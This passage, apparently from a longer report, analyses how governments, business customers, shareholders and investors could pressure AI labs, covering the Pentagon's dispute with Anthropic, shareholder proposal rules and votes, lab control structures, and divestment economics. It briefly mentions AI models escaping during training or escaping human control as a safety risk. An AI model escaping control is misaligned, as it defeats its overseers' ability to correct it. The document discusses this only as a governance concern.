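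Together, the rulings leave Anthropic shut out of the Pentagon's systems and of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Civilian agencies may still buy Claude, and defence contractors may use it for other work. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

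On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Since 2018, the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases.

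### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government argues that voters choose the people who run the armed forces, but not Amodei, so a supplier should not be able to ban by contract a use of AI that Congress has not banned. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, supported the government in the Washington case. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier who can withhold technology or attach conditions to it creates a danger in wartime, even if the supplier means no harm. As a practical example, Michael said that Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit, and no commander would want to wait for an answer during an attack.

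Anthropic replied that it left military decisions to the military and had never objected to a particular operation. It had set limits on two uses in advance, and buyers who disliked them could go to a competitor. It also disputed that every legal use should be allowed, because it considered surveillance law out of date.

The government's argument is a good reason for it not to buy Claude, because an army needs to know what its equipment will do and elected officials are accountable for how the army fights. But the argument does not justify stopping a defence contractor from using Claude to do its own accounts. It is also weaker as an argument about democracy than it seems, because elected legislators have not authorised fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance with AI merely by failing to forbid every form of them. Congress can also still pass a law when a company declines to sell something.

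OpenAI's agreement makes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic look less like one over principle. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion and tightened the terms on surveillance days later. In July it published principles that bar mass domestic surveillance, the directing of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions under its military contracts, according to Broadband Breakfast. As written, these principles go further than Anthropic's two limits. But the weapons clause in OpenAI's February contract only repeated existing rules, so the Pentagon gave up little by accepting it. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information claimed to have obtained.

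The Pentagon did not get Anthropic to drop its limits, but it got what it needed from others. Google agreed to "any lawful use" in April despite its employees' letter. GSA had proposed a similar clause for civilian contracts in March. A lab that wants to sell to the US government now knows that its rivals will probably accept terms it refuses.

The government also found Anthropic hard to do without. In April, while government lawyers were defending the blacklist, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. On 1 December Anthropic began offering a newer version to American public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The teams must first pass Anthropic's own verification programme, a safety condition the seller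 can set because government buyers want the product badly.

### When could buyers raise safety standards?

The Pentagon had three advantages that a buyer with the opposite aim would also need. It could direct a large amount of spending with a single decision. Its demand was easy to check, because it was for specific wording in the contract. And it could buy from rivals that accepted that wording. One of the companies it pressed still refused, so even a buyer with all three advantages can't count on every lab to comply.

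Business customers spend enough to influence AI labs, but they don't act together. Suppose 30 banks each spend $20 million a year with the same lab, $600 million in all, and announce that they will renew only with labs that give an outside evaluator employee-level access and let it publish its findings. The banks could check this with the evaluator and switch to Anthropic if their lab refused. If the lab's managers thought there was a 50 percent chance that the banks would leave, their expected loss from refusing would be $300 million a year in revenue. Admitting a few evaluators would cost far less, so they would probably agree.

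The same banks couldn't win a long delay to a new model. A lab as large as Anthropic, which had $16.8 billion in third-quarter revenue, would lose $840 million if a delay cost it only 5 percent of one quarter's sales. The banks would have no other lab to switch to unless one had already slowed down. They would also need legal advice before acting together, because an agreement among competitors about whom to buy from can break antitrust law. It would be safer for each bank to adopt the same published standard on its own.

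A government could do this more easily because it doesn't need to recruit other buyers. Hegseth changed the terms for all the Pentagon's AI suppliers with one memo. A similar memo could require developers to accept outside evaluation or report escapes during training. The present US administration is unlikely to set such requirements, since it has used its purchasing mainly to reduce developers' control over their models. California and the EU's public bodies are more willing to set conditions, but they buy less. Britain could check a safety requirement more easily than most buyers because it has a government institute that already tests frontier models, but it has not made such tests a condition of purchase.

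## What can shareholder resolutions make a technology company do?

Shareholders in a listed company can question its managers more easily than customers or staff can. Under American rules, anyone who has held a few thousand dollars' worth of shares for long enough can put a request to a vote at the annual meeting, and the company has to send it to every other shareholder. These requests, called shareholder resolutions or proposals, sometimes lead a company to publish a report or change a policy. But no resolution about AI is known to have won a majority, and none seems to have dealt with AI escaping human control.

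### How a request gets onto the ballot

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has regulated these requests since 1942, under what is now Rule 14a-8. A shareholder who has held at least $2,000 of stock for three years may submit one proposal a year, of up to 500 words. Someone who has held stock for only one year must hold at least $25,000 of it. The company prints the proposal in its proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will vote on, so the shareholder doesn't have to pay for a separate mailing (Mondaq, *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*, 2026). The board's reasons for opposing the proposal usually appear after it.

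A company may leave out a proposal for technical reasons, such as a missed deadline or missing proof of ownership. It may also leave out a request that it has already carried out, or one that concerns its "ordinary business", meaning managers' day-to day decisions. A company could probably exclude a request to delay a particular AI model on this last ground, while a request for a report on how the board oversees dangerous models would have a better chance of reaching a vote. Companies can also exclude a proposal that shareholders have voted on in recent years if it got less than 5 percent support after one vote, 15 percent after two, or 25 percent after three or more.

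Most proposals are advisory. State law gives the board the job of running the company, so a proposal that ordered managers to act would usually be improper, and proponents word it as a request. The board can ignore even a large majority, though its members may then lose votes when they stand for re-election. In October 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, questioned whether the law of Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, allows shareholders to vote on advisory proposals. He invited companies to exclude them on that ground, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience And Takeaways For The 2027 Season* (2026).

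Many proposals never reach a vote because the proponent withdraws them in return for a promise. Suppose a pension fund asks a company to publish its rules on selling AI to police forces. The fund expects to lose the vote, but the company doesn't want 30 percent of its shareholders to support the request publicly. If the company promises in writing to publish the rules by June, the fund withdraws its proposal. A court might not enforce such a promise, but the company has a reason to keep it because the fund can file again the following year.

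### What changed when the SEC stopped judging exclusions

Until 2025, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal asked the SEC's staff to confirm that it had grounds to do so, and the company and the shareholder usually accepted the answer. On 17 November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop judging nearly all of these requests. They cited limited resources after that autumn's government shutdown and the extensive guidance they had already published, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026).

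Baker Botts' *SEC to defer to companies excluding most Rule 14a-8 shareholder proposals* explains that companies still had to notify the SEC and the proponent at least 80 days before filing the final proxy statement. If a company said it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal, SEC staff replied that they would not object, without checking that claim. In August 2026 the staff said they would stop sending even these replies, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026).

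Shareholders filed about 789 proposals for the 2026 season, down from 951 the year before. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) gives a lower total, 627, but a similar fall, 19 percent. The SEC's withdrawal was probably only part of the reason. The number had already been falling, and in February 2025 its staff had made social and environmental proposals easier to exclude. Proposals on those subjects fell by about a third in 2026. Proposals on corporate governance, such as how shareholders elect directors, rose by about a fifth, perhaps because companies find them harder to exclude.

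*Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (Holt, Purcell and Zagoroff, 2026) found that companies filed 48.5 percent fewer notices that they would exclude a proposal, so only 12.4 percent fewer proposals reached a vote. A company that excluded a proposal without the SEC's approval risked a lawsuit, and proponents brought six that season. When New York City pension funds sued AT&T, for example, the company agreed to put their request for workforce data on the ballot, where it won 28.7 percent of the vote. Companies were most careful with proponents who could afford to sue. The share of notices concerning proposals from asset managers, pension funds and similar investors fell by more than half, while the share concerning proposals from John Chevedden, an individual who files many of them, nearly doubled.

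Amazon benefited more than most. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve proposals. The SEC's staff agreed to five of the exclusions, proponents withdrew three proposals, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser (a firm that recommends how investors should vote). At the 2025 rate, about two of the seven would have reached a vote.

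### How shareholders voted on AI

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have received most of the AI proposals that went to a vote at American companies. Average support for these proposals at the three was 21.4 percent in 2024, 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026. The main results in 2026 were:

| What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| A report on how data centres and AI affect the company's emissions targets | 18.4% at Amazon; similar proposals got 7.4% at Alphabet and 6.9% at Meta |
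| A report on the risks of using outside data improperly to train AI | 12.3% at Alphabet, 10.2% at Meta |
| A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% at Alphabet |
| Formal responsibility for AI oversight for the board's audit committee | 3.7% at Alphabet |
| A report on water use and AI | 1.5% at Alphabet |
| An AI advisory council to represent workers | 0.001% at Amazon |

Shareholders were more willing to ask for information than to change how a board works. Glass Lewis suggests that investors don't like to overrule directors unless the proponent has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. Audit committees also already have a lot of work.

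The proposal for a worker council at Amazon got 0.001 percent of the vote. Even a proposal on political diversity at Alphabet got 0.16 percent, more than a hundred times as much. The Amazon result suggests that most shareholders never had a chance to vote for the council, perhaps because someone proposed it at the meeting itself and it was not on the ballot that Amazon sent out.

At Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2025, a request for a report on how the company oversees the data used in AI got 13.36 percent of the vote, and one for a report on AI tools for oil and gas production got 8.75 percent, according to Microsoft (2025). Two proposals on human rights got much more support. A request for a report on data centres in countries with poor human rights records got 27.48 percent, and one for a report on whether Microsoft's human rights checks work got 26.34 percent.

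Microsoft shareholders are due to vote on both subjects again on 8 December 2026, along with proposals on climate disclosures and on separating the jobs of chairman and chief executive. The board opposes all four proposals, according to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026). Microsoft kept a similar proposal for an independent chairman off the 2025 ballot without waiting for the SEC's support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan* (2025).

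The proposal on Microsoft's human rights checks is the most relevant to the disputes over military AI. It asks the company to assess whether customers such as armies misuse its AI and cloud services. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the proponents, led by an order of Catholic nuns, hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, almost four times as much as the group that filed in 2025. Microsoft is worth trillions, so they still depend on persuading the large funds.

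### Has any resolution been about catastrophic risk?

Shareholders have apparently not filed proposals specifically about catastrophic risks from AI. Hong's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* lists the main subjects they raised, which include child safety, discrimination, misinformation, surveillance, working conditions and weapons development, but not loss of control over AI or its use to make biological weapons. In 2026 shareholders filed 20 AI proposals across all American companies, and the new subjects described by Zepralka and colleagues, such as the energy that data centres use, are also more immediate than catastrophic risks. One proposal would have made Alphabet's audit committee responsible for overseeing AI in general, and the committee would presumably then have had to consider catastrophic risks.

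One reason is that safety campaigners had few suitable targets. Rule 14a-8 does not apply to private companies. OpenAI was still private, and so was Anthropic until November 2026. Even now, someone who bought Anthropic shares on the first day of trading has to hold them for a year before filing a proposal. Campaigners also tend to ask for pauses and laws, and a request for a pause would probably count as ordinary business.

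But campaigners could already ask Amazon and Microsoft about the models they sell on behalf of other companies. For example, a proposal could request a report on the safety tests Amazon requires before it offers a new model through its cloud service. The report would show whether Amazon uses its position to demand anything of the labs. A fifth of the votes might be enough to get management to discuss the proposal seriously, and neither Amazon nor Microsoft has founders who can outvote all the other shareholders.

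### What did Alphabet's other shareholders want?

Alphabet does have such founders, because it has dual-class shares. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class C shares carry none, while its Class B shares, almost all of which belong to insiders, carry ten. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, own less than a fifth of the company but hold more than half of the votes, so no resolution they oppose can pass. Mark Zuckerberg has similar control over Meta, with 60.8 percent of the votes.

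In June 2026 a proposal to give all Alphabet shares equal votes got 31.2 percent of the vote. If the founders cast all their votes against it, 74 percent of the other shareholders' votes were in favour. Glass Lewis puts the founders' share at 52.9 percent of all possible votes, and turnout was 91.3 percent. So of every 100 possible votes, other shareholders cast 38.4 (91.3 minus 52.9), and the proposal got 28.5 (31.2 percent of 91.3), which is 74 percent of 38.4.

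That estimate is too low, because turnout includes 580 million votes that nobody cast on this proposal. They belong to shareholders who gave their brokers no instructions. Brokers may use such votes to approve the auditor but not to decide shareholder proposals. It is more accurate to start from the number of votes in Alphabet's own filing, which *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) reproduces. Shareholders cast 3.847 billion votes for the proposal and 8.503 billion against. The result then depends on who counts as an insider:

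| Whose votes are removed | Votes removed | Votes left | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | None | 12.35 billion | 31% |
| Page's and Brin's | 7.47 billion | 4.88 billion | 79% |
| All directors' and executive officers' | 7.70 billion | 4.65 billion | 83% |
| All Class B shareholders' | 8.36 billion | 3.99 billion | 96% |

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* uses the last method and calls it conservative, but that method gives the highest figure because it assumes that every Class B shareholder voted against the proposal, including those who are neither directors nor officers. Roughly 80 percent is a safer estimate. It still assumes that the founders voted against the proposal, but that is almost certain because Page alone has more votes than the proposal received.

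The founders' control matters much less for the AI proposals, most of which would have failed anyway. Without Page's and Brin's votes, the request about training data would have got about 31 percent and the one about the audit committee about 10 percent. But dual-class shares can help keep a proposal off later ballots. The request about training data got about 12 percent in both 2025 and 2026, below the 15 percent it needs to return after two votes. Alphabet could therefore leave it out in 2027, even though nearly a third of the votes outside the founders' control supported it.

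At Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and police forces, insiders' votes may have defeated a shareholder resolution for an assessment of the company's effect on human rights. By the proponents' count, 56 percent of the other investors voted for it.

Giving every share one vote would not necessarily make a company more careful about AI. Most shareholders want profits, and Alphabet's investors showed little interest in stronger oversight by the board. Founders who hold most of the votes can ignore campaigners, but also investors who object to delaying a profitable model.

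### Promises that companies made without losing a vote

Since most shareholder proposals lose or never reach a vote, they mainly achieve promises from companies. As You Sow, a group that files proposals on social and environmental matters, asked Microsoft to make its devices easier to repair. It withdrew the proposal in October 2021, when Microsoft agreed to commission a study and make parts and repair instructions more widely available. Microsoft published the study in 2022, and the next year it began selling spare parts for its Surface computers to the public. Microsoft kept the main parts of its promise, although New York passed a right-to-repair law in the meantime, which gave the company another reason to sell parts.

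Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for the police, promised to disclose its direct political spending only after a lawsuit. It had excluded a shareholder proposal from the Nathan Cummings Foundation that asked it to report its political contributions. The foundation sued, and a judge told the two sides to find a compromise. Axon then agreed to "broad and detailed annual disclosure and transparency on its direct political spending", according to the settlement that Holt and colleagues quote. Because the agreement specifies "direct" spending, it may not cover money that reaches politicians through trade associations. The agreement dates only from 2026, and nobody seems to have checked publicly whether Axon has kept to it.

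In September of the same year, Microsoft agreed with Paul Chesser, director of the National Legal and Policy Center, to keep the existing ownership thresholds for shareholder proposals for one year, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). The center, a conservative group, had asked several companies to keep accepting proposals even if the SEC abolished its rule on them. Mr. CorpGov (2026), in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*, describes the agreement as a settlement, and the group's proposal is not among the four on Microsoft's ballot. The promise won't be tested until shareholders file proposals for the 2027 meeting. Microsoft gave up little by making it, but no law required it and other companies had not made the same offer, so the group's proposal very probably caused it.

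Alphabet's new board committee has a weaker connection to shareholder proposals. A lawsuit better explains why the company created its Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. Earlier that year, Alphabet had agreed to set up such a committee to settle shareholders' claims that its directors had exposed it to antitrust penalties. Alphabet did mention the new committee when it opposed the request to give its audit committee responsibility for AI, and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits that request with moving the company before the vote.

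Microsoft's dispute over Gaza also shows how difficult it is to make a company keep its promises. In August 2025 journalists reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store mass surveillance data on Palestinians. Microsoft's first review had found no misuse, but it opened a second and promised to share the facts from it. That September it cut off some of the unit's services. Shareholders voted on the company's human rights checks more than two months later, so the press reports were probably a more important cause than the vote.

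Microsoft published a summary of the review in June 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice says the summary falls short of the promise because it doesn't explain how the investigators worked or whether the data helped the army choose targets in Gaza. The summary also sets no deadlines for the changes it proposes. The group is campaigning for votes, so it has an interest in finding fault, but anyone can check the summary for deadlines. The 2026 proposal gives the nuns a way to press for more.

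### Why boards object

Boards usually reply that they already do what shareholders propose. Alphabet told shareholders in 2026 that its sustainability reports covered water use and that its rules for AI and data covered the material it trains models on. It also argued that a report on how immigration policy affects the company would reveal sensitive information about its workforce. It responded to a proposal for equal voting by saying that its current share structure gives it strategic flexibility.

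These objections are convincing when a proposal would only duplicate an existing report, but less so when shareholders doubt that the company's checks work. At Microsoft, the proponents want evidence that its human rights checks catch misuse, and a description of the checks doesn't provide it.

A more general objection to shareholder proposals is that every owner shares the cost of answering them, while the proponent may hold a tiny stake and care mostly about politics. The SEC argues that most proposals fail, which suggests that other shareholders often don't share the proponents' interests. When Zepralka and colleagues counted, only 36 of the 425 proposals put to a vote had passed.

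A low pass rate can also reflect past success, though. As Holt and colleagues point out, companies have already adopted many of the policies that earlier proposals asked for, so the remaining requests are the ones that companies or their investors like least.

### Why support for AI proposals fell

Most of the fall between 2025 and 2026 probably came from a change in the proposals and not in the voters. Proposals that came up in both years did about as well the second time:

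| Proposal | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and emissions targets, Amazon | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Data used to train AI, Alphabet | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Data used to train AI, Meta | 9.9% | 10.2% |

If old proposals held steady while the average fell, the new ones must have been less popular. Some were unusually specific, such as the one for Amazon's worker council. Conservative groups opposed to social and environmental investing also filed 40 percent of the social and environmental proposals across the market in 2026, up from 29.2 percent the year before. At technology companies, where AI was among these groups' most common subjects, their social proposals averaged only 2 percent support, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). But some proposals from conservative groups do better. The National Legal and Policy Center's request about training data had more independent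 support than any other AI proposal at Alphabet or Meta.

The bigger fall, from 21.4 to 9.8 percent, came between the 2024 and 2025 meetings. Large fund managers may have contributed to it, because they own so much of each company that few proposals can do well without their votes. In February 2025 the SEC warned that funds that press a company's managers too hard might have to file the longer disclosures it requires of investors who seek influence over a company. Several large funds then changed how they talk to companies, and they may also have voted more cautiously. They had other reasons for caution, since Republican politicians had spent years attacking them for supporting climate proposals.

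Proxy advisers have also come under political pressure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules for them and accused them of promoting "radical politically-motivated agendas". The order came too late to affect the 2025 votes, but it could reduce support for shareholder proposals in future. In 2026, social proposals averaged 34 percent support when ISS, the largest adviser, recommended them and 10 percent when it opposed them. Part of that difference may arise because ISS recommends proposals that investors already like.

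### If the SEC abolishes the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. Whether a company has to print a shareholder's proposal would then depend on state law and the company's own rules, according to the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026). The SEC argues that it never had the authority to impose the rule, which it has enforced for almost 85 years. A&O Shearman calls this reasoning "startling" and expects a lawsuit if the SEC abolishes the rule. Before the SEC published its plan, investors warned it in a petition that removing the rule, a "cornerstone" of American corporate governance, would destabilise the system, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*. The change is unlikely to take effect in time for the 2027 season of shareholder meetings.

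Without the rule, shareholders could still raise a proposal at the meeting, but in most cases they would have to pay to send their own voting documents to other shareholders. Many shareholders who don't attend the meeting let the company's managers vote for them. A second change would make proposals harder to pass by letting managers use those votes against a proposal they had left off the ballot, unless those shareholders had ticked a box to stop them.

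If companies were free to exclude shareholder proposals, a large investor could probably still force a vote. When the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club tried to exclude a climate proposal in 2026, Trillium, an asset manager, threatened to bring that proposal and several others under the company's own bylaws. BJ's then agreed to print the original proposal. A religious order or a retired engineer with $2,000 of Alphabet shares couldn't make the same threat, so companies would have less reason to offer them anything. These shareholders would also find it harder to punish a broken promise, since they couldn't count on filing again the next year.

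## Can investors change an AI lab by selling, withholding money or replacing directors?

Besides voting on advisory requests, investors can sell their shares, refuse to provide new money, or try to replace the directors who hire and dismiss the chief executive. Selling shares to another investor has little effect on a lab, and founders or a special body choose the directors at every frontier lab. Refusing new money is more promising, particularly at OpenAI, which was still trying to raise billions in December 2026.

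### Who controls the labs

Two groups choose all seven of Anthropic's directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four. The seven co-founders choose the other three, because they jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). People who bought shares in November can't outvote either group. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) quotes the company's warning that these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

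The founders' share was a late addition to Anthropic's prospectus. The first draft left control with the trust and gave the founders no special share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compared seven drafts.

The trust has limited power despite its four board seats. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), its trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can't dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, though the directors they elect could. thezvi points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so its independence depends partly on Anthropic's staff.

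Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, but they have almost no votes. They hold a class of share that gains a vote only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic already was, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. The foundation received about 26 percent of the business in the reorganisation and Microsoft about 27 percent, though later fundraising has diluted both stakes. Nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time, so the foundation was not much of an outside check. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more influence over the terms. Before they let the reorganisation proceed, OpenAI agreed that its directors would consider only its mission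 when deciding safety questions.

Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which merged with it in February 2026. Shortly before SpaceX listed, he had 42.5 percent of its equity but 83.8 percent of the votes, according to The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights*. OpenAI has postponed its listing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (1 December 2026).

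| Lab | Stock listing in December 2026 | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 | The trust chooses four, the co-founders three |
| OpenAI | Private, with a listing expected in the first half of 2027 | The OpenAI Foundation |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | Musk |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, listed since 2004 | Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
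| Meta | Listed since 2012 | Mark Zuckerberg |

### What does a stock listing add?

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe what could go wrong. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first public filing contained more than 90 pages of risks, including "existential risks to humanity". Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue if the prospectus misstated or left out something important, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

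For later statements, investors must prove that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure that Anthropic's models were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Shareholders would probably lose a lawsuit over that promise, because judges tend to treat such language as too vague to rely on. They would have a better case if Anthropic falsely told them that evaluators had access to a model. Even if they won, they would receive money for a fall in the share price, but the model would stay on sale.

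Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives shareholders another reason to sue. Under Delaware law, people who together own $2 million of a listed company's shares can sue to make its directors balance profit against the public purpose. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares, which a group of campaigners could afford. The founders can't use their votes to stop such a lawsuit. But judges defer to directors who made an informed decision with no conflict of interest, so the campaigners would need evidence that the board had hardly considered safety.

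SpaceX denies shareholders many of the rights that a listing normally gives them. Its bylaws send most shareholder disputes to private arbitration, which the SEC made easier for newly listed companies in September 2025, according to Mondaq's *SpaceX Becomes The First Major IPO Issuer To Implement The SEC’s New*. The bylaws also forbid class actions, in which many investors sue together, but Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reported that lawyers expect a court challenge. A shareholder needs tens of billions of dollars of stock to sue SpaceX's directors on the company's behalf, according to National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026).

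Since 2025 Texas, whose law governs SpaceX, has also let listed companies reject shareholder proposals from anyone who holds neither $1 million of shares nor 3 percent of the votes. SpaceX's bylaws opt out of shareholder proposals, and *More Cos. Will Copy SpaceX's Shareholder Proposal Opt-Out* (Manesh, 2026) predicts that other companies will do the same. Bruce Herbert, an investment manager who has filed a proposal at Tesla, told Reuters that SpaceX's structure "closes the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously".

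Investors could have refused to buy shares on these terms. Before the listing, SOC Investment Group warned them about SpaceX's governance and high valuation, according to Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance*. SpaceX still raised $75 billion, and its shares rose 19 percent on the first day. Investors also have little financial reason to insist on votes. Since 1980, shares in newly listed technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, which Lichtenberg cites.

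### What happens when investors sell

Someone who sells a share in Anthropic takes no money from the company, because another investor buys the share. Divestment, or selling shares for moral or political reasons, can hurt a company only indirectly. If many investors refuse to own a company, the remaining ones have to hold more of it. They want a higher return for the extra risk, so the share price falls. Raising new capital then costs the company more, and it may drop projects that no longer look profitable enough.

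The finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated the size of this effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. If the targeted shares are about as volatile as the whole market, their result is roughly

Δ*k* ≈ *m* × *d* × [*q* / (1 − *q*)] × (1 − ρ²).

Here Δ*k* is the rise in the targeted companies' cost of capital, which is the yearly return that investors demand from them. The other terms are *m*, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds; *d*, the targeted companies' share of the stock market; *q*, the share of all investors' money held by people who divest; and ρ, the correlation between the targeted shares and the rest of the market. If ρ is close to 1, other investors can swap one for the other with almost no extra risk, so divestment has hardly any effect.

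Suppose that investors with 10 percent of all invested money sell their shares in a lab that makes up 3 percent of the market. If *m* is 5 percent and the correlation is 0.7, the lab's cost of capital rises by 0.05 × 0.03 × (0.1/0.9) × (1 − 0.7²), or 0.0085 of a percentage point. That increase would cost Anthropic about $7 million a year on the $79.4 billion it received from its share sale. If its shares were twice as volatile as the market, the cost would be four times as high, or $27 million a year.

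Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that socially conscious investing in recent years has raised the cost of capital by well under one hundredth of a percentage point. They found that investors who divest would need to hold more than 80 percent of all investable wealth to raise it by a full percentage point.

The model may understate the effect because it assumes that other investors respond readily to small price changes, while many funds respond slowly or can't respond at all. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimate that a dollar moved into the American stock market raises its total value by about five dollars, which would be impossible if investors readily sold as prices rose. But even if the effect on Anthropic were fifty times as large as in the first example, it would cost the company about $340 million a year. That is about half a percent of the $69.8 billion it must pay within 12 months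 under its existing commitments, mostly for computing.

Index funds also work against divestment, because they buy whatever is in the stock index they track. The Tech Portal notes that Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, and that funds tracking the index would then have to buy its shares.

Raising a company's cost of capital may also make it behave worse. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, by Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue, found that polluting companies pollute more when their cost of capital rises, probably because they cut long-term improvements to get quick cash. A frontier lab short of money might cut safety research before product development. But it might also have to train a smaller model, which is probably less dangerous. Having less to spend doesn't reduce an oil company's harm as directly, because its existing wells keep producing.

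### Is it better to keep the shares and vote?

Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared selling shares with voting them in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). In their model, a company can avoid harming the public by giving up some profit. If most investors care even slightly about other people, shareholders who vote will choose the socially best outcome. Selling shares achieves this only if everybody cares a great deal.

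Shareholders may vote for a safer policy that lowers profit because each of them bears only a tiny part of the cost. Suppose a safer way of working would cost a company $1 billion in profit and spare the public $3 billion of harm. Someone who owns a millionth of the shares would lose $1,000 if the company adopted it, while society would gain a net $2 billion. If that person values a dollar for strangers at only a thousandth of a cent, the gain is worth $20,000 to them, so they vote for the change. A shareholder who sells instead gives up something personally, such as a well-diversified portfolio, and can't choose how the company behaves.

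The result depends on assumptions that don't hold at AI labs. It requires shareholders to have binding votes in proportion to their shares, to vote as if their own vote could decide the matter, and to agree roughly on what is harmful. At Anthropic and SpaceX, outside shareholders can't win a vote even if they all agree. An investor might also vote against a delay for moral reasons, thinking that slowing one lab would let a more reckless rival win. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting in the model, although neither usually reaches the best outcome.

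### Why did banks hurt South Africa more than shareholders did?

From the 1960s, opponents of apartheid, South Africa's system of racial segregation, pressed universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in companies that did business there. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999), Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan examined share prices when pension funds announced that they would sell, when Congress debated sanctions and when companies left the country. They found no clear effect on the companies or on South Africa's financial markets. Large investors wanted to hold shares in companies that had left, but other investors were willing to own shares in those that stayed.

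Banks did far more damage in 1985 by refusing to renew loans to South Africa. Much of the country's foreign debt was short-term, and banks normally renewed it as it fell due. At the end of July, soon after the government declared a state of emergency, Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its loans, and other banks followed. The rand collapsed, and the government closed the stock and currency markets for several days. On 1 September it suspended repayments on about $14 billion of debt.

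Selling a share transfers it to a new owner, but a borrower whose bank won't renew a loan has to find the money to repay it. If several banks refuse at once, each has a stronger reason to get out before the others. Chase refused to renew its South African loans mainly because it feared losing money, although years of campaigning had also made the loans embarrassing. The debt crisis did not end apartheid by itself, since the government began serious negotiations only in 1990, after further sanctions and continued resistance inside the country.

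Anthropic is much less exposed to a loss of funding than South Africa was. Its cash and short-term investments are nearly twice the payments due over the next 12 months. A lab that depends on money it hasn't raised yet is more exposed.

### What did fossil fuel divestment achieve?

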